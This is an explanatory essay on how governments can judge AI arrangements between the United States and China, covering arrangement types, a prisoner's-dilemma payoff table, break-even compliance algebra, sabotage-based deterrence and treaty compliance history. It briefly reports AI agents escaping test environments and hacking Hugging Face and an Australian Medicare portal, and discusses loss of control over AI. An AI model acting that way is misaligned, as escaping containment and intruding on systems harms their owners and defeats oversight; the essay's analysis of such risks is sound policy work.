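# How to judge an AI agreement with a rival state

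## What rival states negotiate about in AI, and why the usual rules of agreement do not apply

An AI agreement between rival states is an understanding between governments that compete for power. They accept limits on how they build or use artificial intelligence, or duties to each other when they do. A rival here is any government that may gain from breaking its promises, even if it is not an enemy at war. The most important pair in 2026 is the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI.

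The theory behind such agreements predates AI. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. The two sides need not be friends or disarm, and some agreements might even add weapons if that made a surprise attack less tempting. But there must be an outcome that both sides want to avoid. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) lists the ones that Washington and Moscow found during the Cold War, including accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons. Werbach sees frontier AI safety as the nearest modern equivalent, because neither government gains from a system that acts in ways its makers never intended.

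### The range of arrangements

"Arrangement" is a better general term than "agreement", which suggests a signed text, because much of what rivals can usefully settle is less formal than that. The table lists the kinds of arrangement from least to most binding.

| Arrangement | What each side undertakes | Example or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To meet and explain its views | The International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings of scientists from both countries |
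| Incident channel | To report accidents and answer urgent questions | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Joint declaration | To state a shared rule in public | The 2024 US-China understanding that humans decide on nuclear launches |
| Matched voluntary restraint | To hold back for as long as the other does, with nothing signed | US and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 |
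| Verified limit | To stay under a ceiling that the other side can check | The 1972 limits on missile launchers, which each side checked with its own satellites |
| Treaty with inspections | To let foreign inspectors in | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its nuclear inspectors |

The modest arrangements can still be useful. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts that over the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to guess whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. An incident channel is meant to let the two governments talk directly in that situation.

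Governments are far more reluctant to accept inspections, since inspectors see things their hosts would rather hide, but they have accepted them when they were frightened enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) attributes the acceptance of nuclear inspections to the signatories' belief that nuclear war was an intolerable danger, and notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at a third or more. How binding an AI arrangement can become probably depends on whether both governments come to see AI as a similar danger at the same time.

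### Limits on development and limits on deployment

A limit on development restricts work on more capable models. The strictest form is a pause, in which the parties agree to halt that work. Finke considers a ceiling on the compute (the chips and processing time) used to train an AI, and points out that this would slow progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what a fixed amount of compute can produce. "Pacing", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of its competitor Anthropic have both called for, is looser still. Parrack defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for research, while they continue to deploy their existing models.

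A limit on deployment allows models to exist but restricts what people do with them. It can cover military use, as with the nuclear-launch understanding, or access, meaning who may use a powerful model and for what. It can also cover release, above all the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Release is a special case because, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), once the weights are public, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

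The distinction matters because a government can benefit from breaking a deployment limit much sooner than from breaking a training limit. Training a prohibited model takes large data centers and usually months of work before it produces anything useful. Under a deployment limit, the government already has the model and could start using it in prohibited ways the same day. However, a deployment limit requires each side to give up less, since both keep the capability and lose only some of its uses.

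Even that may be too much to ask where the uses are valuable. Werbach doubts that either country would give up using AI to find unknown software flaws to attack, recruit spies through persuasion, or disrupt an enemy's own AI systems. That leaves fewer subjects to negotiate than advocates of a grand bargain would like: accidents, misuse by third parties, and technical matters such as common methods for testing models and standards for openly published ones.

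### Why a promise between rivals is not a contract

No court can hold the United States and China to an AI agreement the way a judge can hold a firm to a supply contract. A complaint about a broken treaty might otherwise go to the United Nations Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. Under some proposals for enforcement, each signatory would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their development by withholding it. Finke hopes for a mechanism like this but does not assume there will be one. Without it, he expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, and he is unsure how much reputation will matter once some states have advanced AI and others do not.

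Each government also knows things the other cannot see, such as how advanced its laboratories are and how much it would sacrifice to win. Even a published model's abilities can be disputed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model, the tests it chose put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a wider set, including some private tests, and put the lag at about eight months. On one private test, which requires a model to rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. It would be much harder to agree about an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot download as they can DeepSeek V4.

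Rival states are also tempted to cheat on an agreement, a problem game theorists study using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government can either restrain its frontier AI or race, and ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell, the first number is the United States' ranking and the second is China's.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
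| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side still gains by breaking it. An agreement helps only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by exposing cheating early enough that the other side can start racing again before the cheater's head start is worth much.

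All of this assumes that both governments prefer shared restraint to a shared race. If the two American numbers were swapped, so that Washington got 3 from a shared race and 2 from shared restraint, it would lose by signing even if China complied fully. This situation is called deadlock. Better verification (the means by which one party finds out whether the other is complying) would not help, because cheating is not the obstacle. Only a different limit, or a concession on some other matter, could persuade Washington to sign.

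Werbach's account of American policy suggests that the game the two countries are playing can change with an election. The Biden administration treated AI as a race that the country could lead but not necessarily finish, which left room for work on shared dangers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race", and a government that truly expects the race to end, and expects to win it, is close to deadlock. Chinese leaders talk more about gaining advantages than about final victory. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes Chinese policymakers as running several races at once, with more weight on efficient models and wide adoption than on being first to human-level AI. A government with those priorities might give up little by accepting a ceiling on frontier training. But it might also prefer the race, because a ceiling signed while China is behind would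 help to keep China behind.

Parrack comes close to the opposite case, in which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not slow the United States down overall. If that is right, Washington should slow down whether or not China signs an agreement, and an agreement would be an added benefit. No government knows its own numbers with any confidence, and much of the disagreement over AI agreements is about what belongs in the table.

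### The balance between the United States and China

The numbers depend in part on who is ahead and by how much. In mid-2026 the usual estimate of the American lead was seven or eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that average.

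Estimates of the American lead from the end of the year are somewhat higher. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put it at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave nine months as the upper figure. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that in early December the best Chinese model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January. It grew from 12 to 18 in little more than a month, as the top American model's score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese model's by 1. Part of the change over the year comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, and Chinese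 models do worse on both.

Other sources make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that it had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. These are percentages of a test score, and a small percentage can correspond to months of progress. When Epoch AI compared openly published models with closed ones in the first months of 2026, a difference of 8 points, roughly 5 percent of the leading scores, corresponded to four months. The estimates in months are more useful to a negotiator, who has to ask how long a rival would need to catch up.

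They still hide differences between fields. On offensive cyber tasks, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and its later tests suggest this gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, performs about as well on AISI's new test ranges as an Anthropic model from June. So the general lead may have widened without adding much safety in one of the fields where a government would most want it.

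*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty with counting months. The gap that matters for an agreement is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. The paper separates China's homegrown capability, which rests on its own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). An American slowdown would also slow China to the extent that Chinese progress is derived, but China would catch up to the extent that its progress is homegrown.

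The difference in compute is larger and probably more durable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. Comparisons between individual companies vary widely. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, while Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. More compute does not speed up research proportionally, because research is hard to split into parallel pieces. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast.

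Much of this imbalance comes from export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. They leave China relying on its own chip industry, led by Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of that of the American chip designer Nvidia. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world.

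Chinese companies have found ways around the controls, however. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the controls have substantially slowed China but not stopped it, and criticizes American officials for taking months to close known loopholes. It also says that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, which helps explain how a country short of chips still produces competitive models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists the routes Chinese companies have used: smuggled chips, chips rented in data centers just outside China, and distillation. In November 2026 the US government and the American labs acted against all three. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, like other arguments for a tougher line, favors a longer lead both to buy time to manage the risks and to strengthen the American position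 in negotiations. To Beijing, the same measures are a reason to doubt that Washington wants a settlement.

Official US-China talks on AI resumed in 2026, after a single round in Geneva in May 2024. Meanwhile, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) reports that both countries keep racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

### The tests

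An adviser to either government can ask eight questions about any arrangement that results from such talks. Their order matters because a bad enough answer to an early question can be enough to judge the arrangement.

1. What would each side get with no agreement at all?
2. How likely is the rival to comply?
3. What exactly does the arrangement limit, and can anyone check that limit without exposing secrets?
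4. Would one side see the other cheating in time to respond?
5. What happens after someone finds a violation?
6. How long can the terms hold as the technology and the temptations change?
7. Do the terms bind both sides equally, in practice as well as on paper?
8. What did each side concede to get them?

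## Comparing the deal with no deal

An agreement is worth signing only if it leaves a government better off than it would be without one. The right comparison is with what each side can expect if the talks fail. Negotiation scholars call this a BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981). A skeptic may mistakenly compare a proposed deal with a perfect one, and an enthusiast may compare it with a catastrophe that might never happen.

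### Mnookin's five questions

Many teachers of negotiation assume that talking is always worthwhile. Robert Mnookin, a professor at Harvard Law School, came to doubt this after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and explained when he would refuse to talk in a lecture, *When Not to Negotiate* (Mnookin, 2003). His later book, *Bargaining with the Devil* (2010), boils the decision down to five questions, which the Harvard Law Record lists:

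1. What are each side's interests?
2. What are each side's alternatives to negotiation?
3. Could any deal serve both sides better than those alternatives?
4. What would it cost to negotiate?
5. If the parties reached a deal, how likely is it that they would carry it out?

A state's interests are different from its demands. Beijing has a standing demand for looser export controls, but the interest behind it could be economic growth, military security or the Communist Party's hold on power, and each would make a different deal attractive.

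The costs in the fourth question are those of negotiating, whether or not a deal follows. Some are direct, such as officials' time and the information that a government reveals in the talks. Mnookin worries more about spillover costs. Talks can set a precedent that encourages others to make threats, and they can discourage the people whose support a government will need if the talks fail. Winston Churchill refused to explore terms with Hitler and Mussolini in May 1940 partly because he thought that merely negotiating would wreck British morale.

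The lecture applies an early version of the framework to two decisions by President George W. Bush. Both adversaries were unreliable. American officials had pressed the Taliban about Osama bin Laden since the 1998 embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania without success, and North Korea had secretly broken its 1994 promise to freeze its nuclear program. Yet Mnookin thought Bush was right to refuse to negotiate with the Taliban and wrong to refuse one-on-one talks with North Korea. The main difference was what the United States could do instead of negotiating. It could expect to overthrow the Taliban, with wide international support. In Korea, an attack on Seoul might have caused up to a million casualties even without nuclear weapons. More sanctions looked futile against a country already so isolated, and ignoring the program would have left almost nothing to stop North Korea from selling a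 bomb. The United States also has no way to get what it wants from China by force without serious harm.

The Afghan case also shows how wrong an estimate of the alternative can be, since the war lasted 20 years and ended with the Taliban back in power. Mnookin would answer that we shouldn't judge decisions by hindsight, because wise ones sometimes turn out badly. Smyth's *Thoughts prompted by Mnookin's Bargaining with the Devil* quotes Mnookin's preferred test from the book, "Did you think it through?"

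Several habits of mind make that difficult. A Harvard Law School article about the book mentions tribalism, dehumanization and moralism, all of which push people toward a fight. Smyth points out that people are also pulled the other way, for example by the call to peace and the wish to accept a share of the blame. An American official may treat every Chinese proposal as a trick because it is Chinese, while a scientist who gets on well with Chinese colleagues may assume that their government shares their fears. In Tufts Magazine's *To Negotiate Or Not?*, the law professor Jeswald Salacuse adds two errors, settling too quickly and rejecting an acceptable offer in the hope of a much better one.

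Mnookin starts from a presumption in favor of negotiation, because he suspects that people in a conflict overestimate the downsides of talking and underestimate the benefits. But he would refuse if no plausible deal beats the alternative, or if nobody on the other side can ensure that a deal is kept. In PBS NewsHour's *Negotiation Expert Robert Mnookin Answers Your Questions* (2010), he told a reader that it often makes sense to negotiate even with people you mistrust, as long as the agreement gives you effective remedies if they break their word.

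Mnookin admits that careful people can apply all this and still disagree, because they make different predictions and hold different values. Smyth also worries that an adviser who takes both sides' interests as fixed will overlook that negotiation sometimes changes what the other side wants. When Nelson Mandela approached the South African government from prison, hardly anyone believed that the white minority would soon accept majority rule, and anyone soberly estimating the odds would have advised against trying.

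### Talking for the side effects

The five questions are mostly about deals, but a government may negotiate without wanting one. Fred Iklé, the American strategist who wrote *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), observed that states also negotiate for side effects, meaning results unrelated to reaching an agreement. They may want to delay the other side, gather intelligence about it or use the talks for propaganda.

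In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min calls such talks insincere and gives a Cold War example. In the early 1970s, several NATO governments wanted to cut their armies. The United States feared that it would have to make up the difference, so it suggested that the alliance instead negotiate joint reductions with the Soviet bloc. Both superpowers then let the talks stall, and they eventually failed. In the meantime, NATO's military spending stayed largely intact, as Washington had wanted.

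Delay is the side effect to watch for in AI talks, because the American lead is only a matter of months and even a short delay matters a great deal. Beijing could use talks to hold off tighter export controls while its companies catch up, and Washington could use them to reassure voters and allies while American labs keep racing. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks China was insincere in the 2024 Geneva talks. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. A Chinese official might reply that the controls were the most important AI issue between the two countries.

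A government can protect itself by continuing to do whatever it would have done without the talks. Brewer recommends in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest* working to improve one's alternatives even while negotiating. Some side effects of talks are also useful to an honest party. Tufts Magazine notes that a party can sensibly open talks just to learn whether the other side has anything to offer, and stop if it doesn't.

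### The break-even probability

A little algebra helps with the decision to sign. Suppose a government is considering a limit on frontier AI and intends to keep it. It assigns a value from 0 to 100 to each of three outcomes:

- C is the value of the deal if both sides keep it.
- R is the value of having no deal.
- S is the value of the deal if the government keeps it and the rival breaks it.

Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Signing then has an expected value of pC + (1 − p)S, and it is better than having no deal when

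pC + (1 − p)S > R.

Subtracting S from both sides gives p(C − S) > R − S, and dividing by C − S gives

p > (R − S) / (C − S).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of compliance above which an agreement is better than none. The numerator is how much worse off the government is if the rival cheats than if it had never signed. The denominator is how much better off the government is, once it has signed, if the rival complies than if it cheats.

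The table works through three cases with made-up values.

| Case | C | R | S | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 80 | 50 | 20 | 30/60 = 50% |
| Racing looks more dangerous | 80 | 30 | 20 | 10/60 = 17% |
| Early detection softens the blow of cheating | 80 | 50 | 35 | 15/45 = 33% |

With the starting values, the government should sign only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to comply. If it decides a race is more dangerous than it had thought and lowers R to 30, a one-in-six chance of compliance is enough. In the last case, R is back at its starting value, but the government would catch cheating early and recover much of its position, so S rises to 35 and a one-in-three chance is enough.

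Two advisers can therefore agree about the rival and still disagree about the deal. Suppose both put the chance of compliance at 40 percent and accept the starting values for C and S. Signing is then worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. An adviser who values the race at 50 will oppose signing, while one who values it at 30 will support it. Such disagreements often sound like arguments about whether China can be trusted, but they are about how bad things would be without a deal.

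The second case is slightly too favorable to the deal. It lowers R because racing is dangerous but leaves S at 20, even though a rival that breaks the deal is still racing and could cause an accident that hurts everyone. If S also falls by 20 points, to zero, the break-even probability is 30/80, or about 38 percent. The danger of racing is still a reason to sign, but a weaker one than the second case suggests.

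Some deals fall outside the formula's normal range. If R is higher than C, no level of compliance is high enough, which is the deadlock described earlier. If S is higher than R, the government gains from restraint even when the rival cheats, so it doesn't need to trust the rival.

The biggest omission is that p depends on the terms. A rival that would cheat on an unverified pause might keep to a limit that inspectors can check, because it would expect to be caught. Stricter inspection could raise both p and S, but it could also lower C by exposing secrets. The government therefore has to estimate all the numbers again for each version of the deal, rather than plug one estimate of China's trustworthiness into every proposal. It should also expect cases between full compliance and betrayal, such as a rival that complies for a year and then cheats a little.

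Beijing has its own C, R and S, which help determine Washington's p. If China fears the race, it will be more likely to keep a deal that ends it.

### An open race

Estimating R means predicting what would happen without an agreement, and predictions differ widely. The simplest is that both countries will keep building AI as fast as they can. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defending that course in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

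Bessent's argument is about p. If China is certain to keep racing, a country that stops gets S, which is normally worse than R. But he was talking about a pause in general, and p might be different for a pause with inspectors than for one without them.

Other supporters of an open race make a case about R itself, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) summarizes and then rejects. They argue that testing requirements would slow American companies down and let China win, and that controls on chips would concentrate power in too few hands. They consider the spread of powerful models tolerable because AI helps defenders more than attackers. If all that is true, a race is not so bad, and few deals would improve on it.

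The three authors (an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI) think it is far more dangerous. They mainly fear AI that takes over AI research. They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of development into a year, and they expect the system's makers would probably lose control of it. A race makes governments more willing to take that risk. The authors contrast this with the first atomic test. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the test would set the atmosphere on fire, whereas officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance above 10 percent of losing control.

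The size of that risk greatly affects R. Suppose a race without a catastrophe is worth 60 to a government on average, and a catastrophe is worth zero. With a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, R is 50. With a one-in-two chance, it is 30. So an adviser who uses the lower number in the table either sees a high risk of losing control or places a low value on the race even if it goes well.

### Widening the lead first

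McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepts that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate, for instance to keep terrorists from making biological weapons with AI. He thinks that a good deal is out of reach for now. As long as China believes that it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, he expects it to reject any serious limit, or to accept one and break it. He sees three ways to change that:

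- Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing keeps its word and doesn't turn its new capabilities against the United States.
- It could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls to widen the American lead.
- It could leave its policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests the year after that crisis.

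McGuire favors maximum pressure, along with talks that cover only safety and not the controls. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimated the American lead at eight months and argued that much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. He expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms that year, and he thinks this is why it depends so heavily on loopholes in the controls. Once China was far behind, he argues, it would see American AI as a serious threat and would welcome even modest limits on it. He thinks China would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that the United States would use its better models to catch it cheating and retaliate.

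His plan follows an old bargaining principle. *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* (Iklé and Leites, 1961) argues that the most important choice a negotiator faces is between an agreement on given terms and no agreement. Each side therefore tries to make "no agreement" look worse to the other, as an army does when it advances during armistice talks. Maximum pressure is meant to lower China's R.

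It would probably raise America's R at the same time. A government with a two-year lead has less to gain from limiting its own models, and might lose interest in the agreement that the lead was supposed to make possible. McGuire's argument works best if Washington decides beforehand which limits it would accept once it has the lead, but he says little about what those limits would be.

Extending the lead would also take time. Even if the rival stood still, the lead could grow by at most one month per month, so going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. The race would continue throughout. The lead had hardly grown by the end of 2026, but this is weak evidence against the plan, because the US government and the labs didn't act together against the main loopholes until November.

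### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing while the United States pulled far ahead. They predict a standoff in which each power threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The logic starts with fear of superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A rival that built it could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other powers therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could start by spying on it and go on to covert sabotage, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers disrupting a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data center's cooling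 system or power supply, then bomb the data center, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the defender can't do much about this. Missiles can destroy any data center above ground, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Each power would know that its rivals could wreck a project that scared them, so none would try to build superintelligence alone. This could happen without long treaty negotiations, since the powers would only need to recognize their situation.

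If they are right, people who expect an unrestrained race underestimate R, because the threat of sabotage already provides some of the restraint that a treaty would. Their argument also counts against a voluntary pause, which they expect governments to break unless it is backed by a threat of force. It is a problem for McGuire's plan too, since a lead of 18 to 24 months might provoke an attack.

Critics question whether the standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that something like it may be the default, but notes that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and the later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's programs. These campaigns were largely one-sided, so they show that sabotage is possible, but not that two powers can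 use it to hold each other back for years.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns of military escalation, especially if AI improves surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and a government would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting the rival's project go ahead. A government could also mistake a stray AI agent in its data center for a rival's sabotage.

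To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to spell out which acts would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, reach formal understandings not to fortify the centers, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Most of these measures would work better as arrangements between the rivals, so this alternative to a treaty still needs a fair amount of negotiation.

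### The case against waiting

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, disputes that waiting benefits the United States. It published its report before talks planned for September 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. The center argues that methods of controlling AI lack time more than anything else, and that the greater risk for both countries is putting off discussion of a slower pace until it is too late. In the formula, this means R falls with every month of waiting.

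The report calls for "mutual self-interest", not mutual trust, and argues that Beijing has such an interest. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably believe that they have their own labs under control. By this reasoning, they should worry more about an American lab that rushes out a model under pressure from investors and competitors, and should want to know what Washington is doing about it. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always stay under human control, and a post from China's state broadcaster proposed that the talks start by separating "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. These statements are suggestive evidence at best, because governments can make them without intending to accept a limit.

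Under these modest proposals, the two countries would set up an emergency channel for AI, try to define what counts as a genuine security threat, schedule regular working-group meetings on pacing, commit to publishing research on how to keep AI under control, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. Publishing the research could be worthwhile even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers might use it to make their own models safer. If so, S would be higher than R, and Washington could go ahead without estimating p.

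The Center sees "little downside" in talking. That is plausible for meetings, but the Center also suggests that American officials brief their counterparts on the OpenAI break-in and take questions, which would reveal something about an advanced American system. Its critics reply that China would not negotiate in good faith and that nobody could monitor or enforce a deal. These objections apply more strongly to signing a limit than to discussing one.

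McGuire and the Center agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both reject waiting for a disaster, and both want talks to focus on safety and not turn into a dispute over export controls. They disagree about what the next year or two would bring. McGuire would use that time to build a lead to bargain with, while the Center fears that AI could advance beyond human control before he had built it.

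## Estimating whether the rival will comply

After working out the break-even probability of compliance, a government still has to estimate how likely the rival is to comply. It can look at the rival's record, its interests and the signals it sends, but all of these can mislead. The record may come from agreements unlike the one on offer, the rival may gain from signing without gaining from compliance, and many signals are easy to send even for a state that doesn't intend to comply.

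### The violations that skeptics cite

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the American free-market think tank R Street Institute, uses two old treaties to argue that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving, and from the end of 1936 the limits no longer bound it. R Street objects that the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer recognized. That is a real drawback of signing, but Japan left legally. It had also broken the treaty by secretly building some cruisers above the weight limit, but the case is mainly evidence that a rival may leave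 an agreement.

The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Washington suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, because the convention has no inspections. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992. The convention is among the worst examples of relying on a rival's word, but the United States gave up less by signing than this history suggests. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, partly because he saw little military use for it.

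Skeptics also cite a large radar that the Soviet Union began building near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. It required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a radar deep inland could help to defend the whole country. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, years before it could have been of any use. Moscow falsely insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviets dismantled it before it went into operation.

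None of these cases involves China. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, but his article gives no examples. Two promises China made to the United States are more recent and closer to the subject.

### Two Chinese promises

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying and had no inspectors, but private security firms investigate break-ins for their customers, which provides some independent evidence. One of them, FireEye, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

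The promise probably doesn't explain the whole fall, which began about a year before Xi made it. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and by the summer of 2015 the US government was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganizing the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking on the side. Some groups may also have become better at hiding.

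The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign against dozens of technology companies. Hacking has continued since. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's discovery that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, including technology and chemical companies. It is plausible that the threat of sanctions restrained China more than its promise did, and that China became less restrained as the threat faded.

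The other promise was the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, in which China pledged to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought about 57 percent of the promised total, and so none of the extra $200 billion. The shortfall has innocent explanations. The pandemic disrupted trade within weeks of the signing, Boeing couldn't deliver its grounded 737 MAX, and the targets were probably unrealistic from the start. China did much better on farm products, buying more than 80 percent of what it had promised.

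The shortfall is a reason not to rely on verification alone, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Anyone could follow the purchases in the monthly trade statistics, yet Beijing missed its target and faced no penalty at the time. Dodge and Hochberg similarly point out that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act.

### Agreements that rivals kept

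Hostile governments have also kept important promises for years. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with each other's inspectors watching. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Their inspectors made more than 300 visits, and both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline.

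Neither treaty is still in force. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was big enough, given China's nuclear buildup.

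The worst secret violation, the Soviet germ weapons program, was of a treaty with no inspections, and the dispute over compliance with the INF Treaty arose after its inspections had ended. Inspections probably improve compliance, but inspected treaties would have a better record even if inspections did nothing, because governments are more willing to admit inspectors when they already intend to comply. The examples skeptics remember are also skewed toward violations, since few people remember an uneventful year of New START.

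### Are high compliance rates good news?

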